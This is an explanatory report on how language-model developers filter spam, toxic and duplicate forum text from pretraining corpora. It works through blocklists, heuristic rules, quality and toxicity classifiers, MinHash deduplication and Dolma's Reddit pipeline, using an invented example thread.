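# Filtering spam and hostile forum text from language-model training data: what is gained and what is lost

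## Forum text in training corpora and why developers filter it

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers usually build one in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model goes through a large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the right answer is always the next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the right answers a little more probable. Corpora now run to trillions of tokens, more than any staff could write or read, so developers take most of the text from the web and clean it automatically.

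Pretraining produces a base model. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for Mozilla, describes the base model as a machine that continues any given sequence. Given a question, it may answer or add three more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. Baack notes that base models do not reliably follow instructions and tend to reproduce problematic material from their corpus. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample requests with good responses. They also often have people rank several of its responses to one prompt, then train the model to favour the kind they ranked highly. Filtering forum text is a decision about pretraining, but most users only use models that have also gone through post-training.

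### How forum text reaches a corpus

Much of the forum text in training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has kept a free archive of web pages since 2008. Its crawler favours domains that many other pages link to. Baack reports that its staff deliberately leave hate speech in because researchers need it to study the subject. Developers therefore train on filtered versions of the archive, such as C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from a 2019 snapshot.

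Web-crawl corpora contain boilerplate from discussion pages. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced an 800-gigabyte open corpus, lists about 180,000 occurrences of a menu prompt from standard forum software in its phrase counts for Common Crawl. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) reports that C4 contains more than 750,000 copies of the line that invites blog readers to follow the responses to a post.

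A thread, meaning a forum submission together with the comments that reply to it, can be lost before any filter is applied. A program first has to extract readable text from the page's code and discard menus and other boilerplate, and some of these programs treat every block marked as a comment as boilerplate. This removes reader responses from a news page, but it removes the main content of a forum page. *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark of extraction programs, scores them from 0 to 1 on how well they recover the wanted text and leave out the rest. The programs scored between 0.871 and 0.932 on articles and between 0.520 and 0.794 on forums. The sample had only 113 forum pages, so the exact ranking of programs is uncertain, but the gap between forums and articles is too wide to be explained by the small sample.

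Developers can also collect a forum's posts in bulk instead of relying on a web crawl. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA collection of 59.1 billion tokens of conversation, just under 5% of the company's English corpus. Most of it came from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit. Because one Reddit comment can draw many replies, threads branch, and copying each branch in full would repeat the opening post. The team therefore kept only the longest conversation under each post, which discarded every side branch, regardless of quality, before any toxicity filtering. It replaced usernames with random strings, so that a model could still tell the speakers apart, and dropped conversations that scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API, a public classifier that scores how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or threatening.

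Other corpora also take text directly from forums, including *The Pile*, which has text from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. *Testimole-Conversational* (2026) gathers 30 billion words posted on Italian discussion boards between 1996 and 2024, partly because many old boards have already disappeared.

Crawling is getting harder as more sites restrict it through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the largest web domains behind C4 and two similar corpora. In the year to April 2024, the share of those domains' tokens on sites that fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. News sites, forums and social media drove the increase. If crawlers respect these restrictions, new snapshots will contain less forum text than old ones, and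 any text a filter removes will be harder to replace.

The most direct estimate of how much forum text a corpus holds comes from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a small classifier to sort pages into 24 formats and ran it on 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, after rule-based cleaning and deduplication (the removal of identical or nearly identical text). Discussion forums and comment sections together came to 8.3%, question-and-answer forums to 0.8%, and pages that were mainly spam or advertising to 2.2%. Discussion of all kinds therefore made up about 9%, but forums proper must account for less, because the team merged them with the comment sections of news sites and blogs after finding that the labelling model could not reliably tell the two apart. The 9% may also miss some discussion, since each page received a single label and a long quarrel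 beneath a news article may count as news. The classifier also makes mistakes. It matched the much larger model it was trained to imitate on 91.8% of the pages where the larger model was confident.

A second estimate, from *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025), is consistent with the first. The paper lists 314 billion tokens of "interactive discussion" in an English web corpus that had been deduplicated but not otherwise cleaned. That is about 11% of the total for the paper's nine main text types. The figure is rough because one document can carry several labels or none. A tenth of ordinary web text is a fair working number for discussion in the broad sense, but not for forums alone.

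### Spam, hostile text and argument

Spam is text that someone posts in bulk to advertise, attract clicks or fill space. Hostile text is what a reader would judge to be insults, slurs, threats or contempt. Substantive argument offers reasons, evidence or instructions that another reader could use or dispute. All three turn up in the same thread. Spam depends on why someone posted, hostility on the tone, and argument on the content, so a single post can be both hostile and substantive.

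Suppose a man on a home-repair forum asks why a lamp socket gave him a shock with the switch off. One reply says, "Because you put the switch on the neutral, you moron. The socket is still live. Kill the breaker and move the switch to the hot wire." This reply is abusive but correct. Another thanks him for a wonderful article, promises to bookmark the site and ends with a link to a mattress shop. It is polite but contains no useful information.

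A toxicity classifier would very likely score the first reply as the more toxic one. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) repeats the usual definition of toxicity from earlier work, which is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a ...". This definition covers such language even if it is true or useful. In practice, a text counts as toxic when its score passes the developer's threshold, whether or not a reader would call it hostile.

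Quality ratings can also depend partly on whether a text is hostile. When Parmar and colleagues had people grade web pages as high, medium or low quality, the instructions automatically made any page with profane or toxic content low quality, however good its reasoning. The instructions for sorting pages by type put toxic text under "miscellaneous" by default, so the reply about the lamp might not count as an online comment. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, criticize single quality scores for mixing separate properties. Their models rate a document on 18 properties, with separate scales for commercial bias, safety, information density and depth of reasoning. A developer could then select for reasoning, filter out advertising, and decide separately whether to keep rude text. Idahl and colleagues had not yet tested whether text selected this way trains a better model.

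Spam is not always easy to separate from other text either. *No comments* (2021), a paper on website analysis, describes a French site campaigning against aluminium in vaccines whose own vocabulary was swamped by clothing advertisements in the comments. A filter for health topics could have removed those advertisements. If the spammers had been selling medicines, as spammers often do, the same filter might have kept their posts as relevant.

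Forum text may also be worth keeping for what it can teach a model. *Testimole-Conversational* argues that boards are full of people who ask for practical help and get it, which may improve a model's problem-solving. It also argues that examples of moderators dealing with heated exchanges may help a model to recognise and handle belligerence. Both are hypotheses that only a training experiment can settle.

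### What filtering is meant to achieve

Developers filter partly to avoid wasting computation. Training on a token from a mattress advertisement takes as much computation as training on one from a physics lecture. The raw material is also very repetitive. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) began with 248.4 billion documents from 101 snapshots of Common Crawl and ended with 23.6 billion. Most of the reduction came from steps that did not assess quality. Deduplication alone removed 71.6% of the documents, and restricting the corpus to English halved what remained. The rules against low-quality pages then removed about a third of the rest.

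Developers also filter forum text to make model output less toxic. A base model learns to produce text like that in its corpus, so a corpus with many insults should make the model more likely to produce insults. Filtering removes them before pretraining, whereas post-training is meant to suppress the behaviour after the model has learned it.

Developers also want models to memorise less. A model may later reproduce a passage word for word if it occurs many times in the corpus. That matters when the passage contains someone's private details or the answers to a test that researchers will use to evaluate the model. Forums are prone to repetition because their software often copies earlier posts into replies and serves the same thread at several addresses.

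None of these aims requires removing arguments, but filters remove some as a side effect when useful posts have the features that the filters measure.

### Knowledge, bias and character

Filtering could change a model's knowledge, which here means the share of questions it answers correctly on standard tests. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and ARC uses school science exams. Knowledge here also includes skills such as toxicity identification, the ability to recognise toxic text when asked to classify it. But Myntti and colleagues point out that a model trained on song lyrics will look poor on tests that don't involve writing poetry. Forum text may be undervalued for the same reason, since none of their nine tests checks whether a model can follow a dispute among several speakers.

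Bias means a systematic difference in how a corpus or a model treats groups of people or points of view. Researchers measure it in a corpus by comparing how often a filter removes text by or about different groups. They measure it in a model by comparing how well the model predicts writing in different dialects and how toxic its continuations are when prompts mention different groups, and by checking which way its answers to political questions lean.

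A model's character is the manner and dispositions it shows across many prompts. Researchers most often measure it by toxic generation, which is how often or how strongly a classifier scores the model's output as toxic. They also give models questionnaires and invented dilemmas and count how often each kind of answer appears. Post-training exists largely to shape manner, so a difference in character between two base models may shrink or disappear in the finished assistants. Character is therefore worth measuring both before and after post-training.

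### Audits and ablations

An audit measures what a filter removes or keeps, without training a model. Elazar and colleagues built tools to count and search text, and ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora, looking for duplicates, toxic language and personal information among other things. To see what a filter did, an auditor also needs a baseline of what was there before. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides some of this baseline through statistics on web domains in 96 unfiltered snapshots, and also provides the addresses of pages in three filtered corpora. An audit can establish that a blocklist (a list of words or web addresses that cause a text to be removed) deletes one community's pages more often than another's, but not that a model trained on the result is any worse.

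That requires an ablation, an experiment in which researchers train models on versions of a corpus that differ in one choice and compare the results. Parmar and colleagues, for instance, changed one step of their process at a time, trained a model of 2 or 8 billion parameters on each version, and gave every model the same tests. Because everything else stays fixed, a difference in scores larger than chance variation is evidence that the choice caused it.

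Myntti and colleagues trained every model for up to 100 billion tokens, so adding discussion text to a mixture meant using less of some other text. An experiment of this kind compares forum text with whatever text takes its place, and the result can depend on what that text is. Many ablations filter web text in general, so forums are only a small part of what changed and the result may not hold for them. The models are also usually small base models, because training a large one twice is expensive, so it is unclear how much of a difference would remain at full size and after post-training.

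## How blocklists, classifiers and deduplication judge a thread

Every filter applies a rule to a unit of text, such as a page, post, paragraph or sentence, and usually keeps or removes the whole unit. A web crawl normally delivers a thread as one page, whereas an archive such as Pushshift supplies the posts separately. The same rule can therefore keep a post from one source and remove it from the other.

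The lamp example, extended into an invented thread of six posts, shows how this works. The title is "Why did my lamp shock me with the switch off?", and the posts are:

1. Spam. "What a wonderful article! I have bookmarked your site and will return." On a new line: "Best mattress deals here:" and a link.
2. The abusive but correct answer. "Because you put the switch on the neutral, you moron. The socket is still live. Kill the breaker and move the switch to the hot wire."
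3. A slur, quoted in order to condemn it. "Last week someone called a beginner a [slur] for asking this. That word is vile, and the moderators should ban anyone who uses it." The real post would spell the word out.
4. The forum's FAQ on electrical safety, about 1,000 words long, which members paste under most beginners' questions.
5. A reply that quotes post 2 in full and adds, "Can confirm. Mine was live as well."
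6. A calm argument. "A lamp switch should break the hot wire. If it breaks the neutral instead, the bulb goes out but the socket stays connected to the supply, and a person touching it can complete the circuit to ground. I would also fit a polarized plug, because with the old kind you can bring the fault back just by turning the plug around."

The thread is only an illustration, and so are the scores that its posts receive below.

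### Blocklists

Dodge, Sap and colleagues explain in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that C4 leaves out any page containing a word from its blocklist, a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". A single use of a listed word excludes the whole page, whatever the writer meant by it.

If the blocklist contains the slur in post 3 but not "moron", it removes the whole page, including the FAQ and the calm argument, because one member objected to a slur. Applying the same list post by post would remove only post 3. That would keep the other five posts, including the insult in post 2, but still lose the condemnation of the slur. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's blocklist disproportionately removed text from and about minorities.

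The rule also removes long pages more often than short ones, even when their language is no ruder. If each word has the same small chance *p* of being on the list, independently of the others, the rule keeps a document of *n* words with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, it keeps a 200-word post 98% of the time, a 5,000-word thread 61% of the time and a 20,000-word thread 14% of the time. In practice, swear words are concentrated in some threads and absent from many others, so the rule keeps more long threads than the formula predicts.

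C4's sizes fit this pattern. Dodge and colleagues report 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with the blocklist, and 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without it, so the blocklist removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Each of the 30 million removed documents had at least one listed word, so the unfiltered corpus had at least 1.5 listed words per 10,000 tokens, and the value of *p* used above is not extreme. Length may not be the whole explanation, though. Long documents can also differ in kind, and novels and forum threads may well contain more swearing than product pages.

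Developers also use blocklists of web addresses, often before they extract any text. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a German-first model for phones, calls address lists common and C4's bad-words filter optional. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes removing about 1% of the pool because the pages' addresses contained banned words or parts of words. Forum software often puts a thread's title into its address, so one banned word in a title could remove a thread whose posts would all have passed.

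### Heuristic rules

Heuristic rules set fixed limits on features such as length, repetition and punctuation. C4 drops lines that have fewer than three words or do not end in a mark such as a full stop, and pages that have fewer than five sentences. On a forum page, the lines that show who posted and when rarely end in a full stop, so C4 would tend to delete the speakers' names and run their posts together. In post 1, it would delete the line with the mattress link and keep the praise.

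The other widely copied set of rules comes from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021. The rules require, among other things, that a document have between 50 and 100,000 words, an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, and at least two of eight common English words, such as "the" and "with". Limits like these catch lists of part numbers and strings of random characters. They do not test whether a text is true, useful or polite.

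The example page easily passes all of these limits, but most of its posts would fail if judged separately. C4's five-sentence minimum would leave only the FAQ and post 5, and three of post 5's five sentences are someone else's. Gopher's 50-word minimum would leave only the FAQ and the calm argument. Judging each post separately therefore keeps a blocklist from removing the whole thread because of one post, but any minimum-length rule can then remove the short posts.

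The heuristic steps in *Olmo 3* together removed 76% of the pool. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) built *Dolma*, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, using all of Gopher's rules but only the punctuation rule from C4. In their web text, Gopher's rules marked 15.2% of characters for removal and the punctuation rule marked 22.7%.

### Quality classifiers

To build a quality classifier, a developer typically trains a small model to tell examples of good text from a sample of ordinary web text. The model then scores each new page by how closely it resembles the good examples. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) scores pages with ten existing classifiers, six for quality and four for topic. It uses "quality" to mean only predicted usefulness for pretraining, which is a stand-in for how well the finished model does on tests.

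*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's report on GPT-3, describes an early and influential classifier. Its good examples came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, and its contrasting examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl. WebText was a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, so their votes helped choose the good examples, but it did not include the threads about those pages.

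The classifier was a logistic regression on word counts. It gave each word a weight, added up the weights of the words in a document and turned the total into a score between 0 and 1. Word order did not affect the score, so the calm argument would score the same if its words were shuffled into nonsense.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt this classifier from 240 million tokens of good examples, a third each from Wikipedia, books and an open version of WebText, and 240 million tokens of Common Crawl. The copy correctly sorted 91.7% of new texts into these two groups. Common Crawl contains good pages too, so this figure measures how well the copy told the groups apart, not how often the higher-scoring text was better.

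OpenAI did not keep everything above a fixed score. For each document its program drew a random number, and kept the document if the number was larger than 1 minus the score. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes this as drawing the threshold at random, with one setting, α, to control how permissive the filter is. NumPy, the mathematical library that supplied the function, documents the numbers as coming from a Lomax distribution, which starts at zero and has no upper limit. It follows that

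chance of keeping a document = (2 − score)^−α

OpenAI set α to 9, which gives a document with a score of 0.9 a 42% chance of staying, one with 0.5 a 2.6% chance and one with 0 a 0.2% chance. With α at 1, a document with a score of 0.5 would have a 67% chance. OpenAI used a random draw because it wanted mostly high-scoring documents along with a few that were unlike its good examples.

Suppose the calm argument would score 0.9 on its own, but the whole page scores 0.5. Because the classifier scores the page as a unit, the argument's chance of reaching the corpus falls from 42% to 2.6%.

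Many developers now use fastText, a fast classifier. It learns a set of numbers for each word or short phrase, averages them over the document and computes a score from the average. A good post therefore affects the score only in proportion to its share of the page. On the example page, the score would depend mostly on the FAQ.

Some newer classifiers learn from grades. FineWeb-Edu's developers had a large language model grade web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict the grades. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much such classifiers respond to style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style, with instructions to keep the information the same. The mean score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the scores from two similar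 classifiers rose by more. With a cut-off of 3, the rewriting moved 5% to 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, from rejected to accepted.

These figures are approximate because the rewriting may also have changed some of the content. But FineWeb-Edu's scores rose in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined. A correct forum answer can score too low because of its style, just as a dull page can score too high because it is written like an encyclopedia.

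These three classifiers also share a base model that can process only 512 tokens at once. The calm argument sits below more than 1,000 words of other text, so it has no effect on the score if a developer passes in only the start of each page.

Perplexity is another way to compare a page with Wikipedia. The developer trains a simple language model on Wikipedia and measures how badly it predicts the page. If the model assigns the page's words an average probability (geometric mean) of 1 in 300, the page's perplexity is 300. CCNet, a widely used program for cleaning Common Crawl, sorts pages into three buckets by perplexity. In Soldaini and colleagues' web text, 21.9% of the content fell into the most Wikipedia-like bucket, 28.5% into the middle one and 49.6% into the least Wikipedia-like. To their surprise, the heuristic rules left these proportions unchanged, which suggests that the rules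 and perplexity measure different things.

*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, combined the buckets with a quality classifier. It kept the most Wikipedia-like pages of its French web text if they were rated medium or high quality, and the middle pages only if they were rated high. It discarded the rest, including every page in the bottom bucket regardless of rating. Pages full of slang and sentence fragments are likely to end up in that bucket, even if they contain correct answers.

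### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from text that people have labelled, usually online comments. Perspective API, which Parmar and colleagues used on Reddit conversations, has long been the standard choice. Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes it, stopped taking new requests for access in February and plans to shut it down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Developers will go on using corpora that Perspective helped to filter, but they will need another tool to filter new ones.

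Soldaini and colleagues trained their own fastText classifiers, one to detect hate and one to detect obscenity, on a public set of comments that people had tagged with labels such as "insult", "threat" and "obscene". They then scored web text sentence by sentence and deleted every sentence that scored above a threshold.

In post 2, this method would probably delete "Because you put the switch on the neutral, you moron" and keep the other two sentences, which would remove the diagnosis along with the insult. In post 3, it might delete the sentence with the slur and leave a complaint about "that word" without the word it refers to.

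The threshold determines how much text counts as toxic. At 0.4, Soldaini and colleagues' classifiers removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the content, and at 0.0004 they removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Most sentences scored close to 0 or close to 1, and the team expected similar results from any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. Only an extremely low threshold removes the many sentences that score just above zero.

A developer who wants one score for a whole page also has to decide how to combine the scores of its parts. For Llama 2, Meta scored each line with HateBERT, a language model further trained on comments from banned Reddit communities, and then averaged the scores. Soldaini and colleagues conclude that Meta used these scores to describe its corpus, apparently not to filter it.

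Suppose three of the example page's 40 lines score 0.95 and the rest score 0.02. The average is 0.09, so a filter that removes pages averaging above 0.4 keeps the whole thread, including the insults. A filter that removes any page with a single line above 0.4 deletes all six posts. Averaging thus favours long pages, while the single-line rule, like a blocklist, penalises them.

Filtered documents can be set aside instead of deleted. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese models, describes moving documents with a toxicity score above 3 into a separate subset of 3 billion tokens, which other researchers can still study.

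Perspective is closing, and the large language models likely to replace it are more prone to wrongly flag comments that say "you", which matters for forums. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven models with human raters on news comments. Among comments the raters had judged non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku also labelled a sentence recommending that "you" read an awesome article as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they".

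People address each other more often as an exchange goes on. In the same data, 23% of non-toxic opening comments contained a second-person word, compared with 61% of non-toxic comments six or more replies down. A filter based on Haiku's labels would therefore remove more harmless text from long exchanges than from opening posts. It might also wrongly remove practical advice, which is often addressed directly to the person who asked. Yue and Vance found the same bias on Reddit, though they were studying how to measure toxicity and did not filter a pretraining corpus.

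### Posts in context

Most toxicity classifiers score a post without using the post it replies to. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) instead had people label Reddit comments in the context of their threads. One ten-comment thread is about Ukrainian refugees who joined a Pride parade in Poland. The annotators found a toxic implication in five of the comments, classed four as counterspeech (replies that argue against such comments), and classed one as non-toxic.

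The opening comment was one of the five, although it contains no rude words. Its writer asks why the Ukrainians think they may protest in a country that is not theirs. Much of the harshest language is in the counterspeech. One person replies by asking whether a guest who saw his host commit a rape should keep quiet because it was not his house. A blocklist with words for sexual violence would remove this reply and keep the comment it answers.

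*ToxiREX* has a separate label for comments that are toxic only in their wording, which would suit post 2. But even with the thread in front of them, people often disagreed on whether a comment was potentially toxic, so no classifier can match all of them. Their agreement averaged 0.42 across six languages, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, measured how often context changes the label. One group of people labeled 6,846 Reddit replies after seeing the comments that prompted them, and another group labeled the replies alone. Of the replies that the first group saw as opposing hate, the second group called 18.7% hateful and 55.1% neutral. A filter that followed the second group's labels would delete almost a fifth of the replies that opposed hate. It would also keep 34.2% of the replies that were hateful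 in context, because they looked neutral alone.

Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), showing people the parent comment and the discussion title changed the labels of only 13 comments, or 5.2% of a small sample, with changes in both directions. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) also found that context usually made no difference. When it did, it mostly made the comment seem less toxic. Yu and colleagues used a list of hate words to collect their comments, which probably explains much of the difference between the findings. A classifier that lacks context may therefore do well on most forum posts but still make many mistakes on those containing hostile words, where its decisions matter most.

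Supplying the parent comment may not fix this. Yue and Vance found that Haiku rated deeper replies as more toxic even though the human raters did not, and this false trend grew stronger when Haiku also received the parent comment.

### Deduplication

Deduplication compares texts with one another, so whether a post is kept depends on what people have posted elsewhere. The simplest method is exact matching, in which a program computes a short fingerprint for each text and drops any text whose fingerprint it has already recorded.

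Soldaini and colleagues used exact matching to deduplicate web text in three stages. Matching addresses removed 53.2% of the documents, matching whole documents removed 14.9% of what remained, and matching paragraphs removed 18.7% of paragraphs. On the example page, paragraph matching would delete the FAQ if an earlier page had it, which would lose nothing. But it would also delete the quotation from post 5, and "Can confirm" would then seem to confirm whatever came before it.

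Exact matching misses copies that differ by even one character, and copies of a forum page often differ in their dates, view counts or order of posts. MinHash also finds near copies. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the total number of distinct sequences in both.

Comparing every pair of documents directly would take far too long, so the program applies a hash function, which turns each sequence into an arbitrary-looking number, and records only the smallest number for each document. Every distinct sequence in a pair of documents is equally likely to have the smallest number in the pair. The two recorded numbers match if both documents contain that sequence, which happens with probability *s*, the fraction of the pair's distinct sequences that appear in both.

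The program repeats this with many hash functions and arranges the results in *b* groups of *r* numbers. Two documents match if they agree on every number in at least one group. They agree on a given group with probability *s*^*r*, so

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

With *r* = 8 and *b* = 14, two documents with a similarity of 0.5 match 5.3% of the time, and two with a similarity of 0.75 match 77% of the time. This steep rise lets a developer remove near copies while keeping most documents that only share some passages.

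Replies that quote a post are often near copies of it. Post 2 has 26 words, which make 22 five-word sequences. Post 5 contains all of these and adds seven more, so the similarity is 22/29, or 0.76. If each post is a separate document, the two have about an 80% chance of matching. If the program then keeps post 2 and drops post 5, the corpus loses the only independent confirmation of the answer. If the member had added 22 words instead of seven, the similarity would have been 0.5 and both posts would probably have survived.

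Signatures have the same effect. If a member ends every post with the same 60 words, two posts with unrelated ten-word answers have a similarity of 0.74 and match 72% of the time.

When the program deduplicates whole pages, quotations within a thread matter much less, because it compares pages only with other pages. Pasted text can still get a thread deleted. In the example thread, the FAQ has about 1,000 words and the rest about 170. Another thread with the same FAQ, but a different question and about 170 words of different answers, would have a similarity of roughly 0.75 to the example. The program would have a 77% chance of treating the two threads as copies and deleting one of them, which could remove the calm argument.

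### Splitting a thread into posts

Soldaini and colleagues had to decide how to divide 378 million Reddit posts into documents. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on three versions of the data: separate posts, comments joined into partial conversations, and whole threads. Separate posts gave the best results. They suspected that the formatting they had added to the joined versions hurt the results, and left better formats to future work. Their tests, like those of Myntti and colleagues, did not check whether a model can follow a discussion.

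After splitting the threads, the team dropped comments shorter than 500 characters. They also dropped comments whose upvotes exceeded their downvotes by less than three, partly because low scores are more common deep in a thread and on posts that provoke angry exchanges. A separate blocklist excluded everything from 26,123 Reddit communities.

In one study, quality, toxicity and deduplication filters overlapped little in what they removed from web text, so the losses compounded. Three independent filters that each remove 20% of a corpus leave about 51% of it.

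The 500-character minimum alone would remove five of the six posts in the example, including the calm argument, which is about 320 characters long. Only the FAQ would be left, and deduplication would keep a single copy of it.

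## What developers report about their filters

For most models, outsiders can learn how the developer filtered forum text only from what it has published. A few developers have released their code and the filtered corpus. Many have published only a sentence or two, and some have published nothing.

### A survey of 55 reports

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to see how developers remove harmful content from pretraining corpora. They chose the models from six public leaderboards, searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "hate", and sorted the methods they found into eight strategies.

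| Strategy | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Trains only on sources that researchers already trust | BERT, trained on Wikipedia and books |
| Document seeding | Uses a simple rule to choose pages from the web | OpenWebText, made of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times |
| Quality-based | Removes documents that look too unlike a set of good examples | GPT-3 |
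| Toxicity classifier | Removes text that a classifier scores as harmful | Dolma |
| Rule-based | Removes text that contains listed words or breaks other fixed rules | C4 |
| Address blocklist | Removes listed websites | Falcon |
| Human-in-the-loop | Involves people in choosing or labelling the data | BLOOM, whose developers asked language researchers which sites to crawl |
| Safety policy | Applies its own policy and judges the result itself | Gemini |

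None of the eight is specific to forums. The last one covers very different practices. Google wrote that it removed harmful content from Gemini's data in line with its policies. According to the survey, Meta detected toxic text in Llama 3's data but kept it and used the labels at a later stage. Ten more models, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, appear under the heading "not mentioned".

Stranisci and Hardmeier also describe a trend towards vaguer disclosure. The developers of early models such as BERT did not discuss harmful text. Later ones published their filters, and C4 came out in both filtered and unfiltered versions. Recent reports tend to follow the standard documentation templates but fill them with generic descriptions. Google's report on Gemma, for example, mentions filtering with heuristics and classifiers "to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances". A reader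 cannot tell which classifiers Google used, where it set the threshold, or whether it removed sentences or whole pages.

The survey attributes the more open period to an influential 2021 critique of large language models. That explanation is doubtful because C4, the survey's main example, is older than the critique. Other evidence supports the trend itself. Soldaini and colleagues reviewed what developers had disclosed and wrote that they knew "next to nothing" about Claude's pretraining data. For PaLM 2, they could establish that Google had used Perspective API to identify toxic text, but not what it had then removed.

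If a report doesn't mention filtering, that is only weak evidence that the developer didn't filter. The survey lists GPT-4 under "not mentioned", but Soldaini and colleagues, who also drew on the model's system card, found that OpenAI had reported using word lists and classifiers to remove documents that broke its usage policies, including erotic content. A report that does mention filtering is better evidence, but only that the developer used some filter. People outside the company need the text or the code to find out how much the filter removed, or whether it removed the right things.

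### How Dolma handled Reddit

Soldaini and colleagues, who built Dolma at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), give the fullest public account of how a developer filtered forum posts. Reddit supplied 89 billion of Dolma's 3.06 trillion tokens (2.9%) but 8.6% of its documents, because each post is a separate document and averages only about 240 tokens.

The team compiled its blocklist of 26,123 communities by merging several existing lists of banned communities, most of which came from posts on Reddit. It then added every community where more than 10% of posts were tagged "not safe for work". The filter removed all posts from these communities, even if nearly 90% of a community's posts had no tag.

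The team dropped posts from the remaining communities if their authors had deleted them or marked them "over 18", or if moderators had removed them. Reddit's moderators had therefore already done some of the filtering, under rules that vary by community.

The 500-character minimum and the vote threshold applied to comments. The team set a minimum of 400 characters for opening posts, because the ones it looked at seemed better than the comments. It also dropped anything longer than 40,000 characters.

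The team applied the same toxicity classifiers to Reddit as to web pages, with the same threshold of 0.4, but was stricter about personal information. On a web page with a few email addresses or phone numbers, it replaced each one with a placeholder. Reddit posts are short, so it removed the whole post instead. This would have removed even a good answer that included a supplier's phone number. The team also deduplicated whole posts, partly to catch "copypasta", text that Reddit users paste repeatedly as a joke.

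Even this account has gaps. The datasheet at the end of the paper differs from the main text on several points. It gives 500 characters as the minimum for opening posts as well, and it describes masking personal information and deduplicating by paragraph. It is also unclear how much these rules removed, because the datasheet gives removal rates for many of the web filters but none for the Reddit ones. Soldaini and colleagues write that they started from 378 million posts, but they list 377 million Reddit documents in the finished corpus. According to the datasheet, the filters reduced the Reddit data substantially, so 378 million is probably the number of posts left after most of the filtering.

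The team tested its toxicity classifier for bias against different varieties of English, a step that Stranisci and Hardmeier single out as unusual. To do this, it counted how many unfiltered comments from Reddit communities devoted to particular countries the classifier marked as toxic. At every threshold, the results for any two countries differed by less than 5%, and the team concluded that there was little or no bias.

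That conclusion assumes that most people in a country's community speak that country's English and that the communities are about equally toxic. The test also did not cover dialects within a country, such as African American English. If the classifier marked only a few percent of comments in each community, a gap of four percentage points could mean it marked one group's comments twice as often as another's.

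### Separating posts from their threads

These rules apply to posts one at a time because single posts had performed better than partial or full threads in the ablation by Soldaini and colleagues. The partial threads combined comments into a dialogue, up to a maximum reply depth, and kept the opening post separate. The full threads used indentation, as in computer code, to show which comment answered which.

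The team trained each model on up to 150 billion tokens. Models trained on single posts did best both at predicting other text, such as pages from C4, and on tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a situation. The paper plots these results as curves without giving scores, so readers can rank the formats but can't determine the exact margins between them.

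Soldaini and colleagues suspect the added formatting, but they also suggest in an appendix that joining comments may have brought in undesirable text, "such as short and repeated comments". If the formatting was at fault, a more natural layout might make threads as useful as single posts, or more so. If short comments were at fault instead, the experiment mostly shows that comments such as "lol" and "this" are poor training text, and it provides little evidence about the value of context.

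The size of the models' context window may also have contributed to the result. The models could process 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,800 words of Reddit text at the team's rate of 1.15 tokens per word. In a longer thread, a late comment could easily fall outside the window that held the post it answered, so the full-thread models would have received the indentation without the context. Olmo 3, a more recent Ai2 model, can process about 65,000 tokens, so the 2024 result may not hold for current models.

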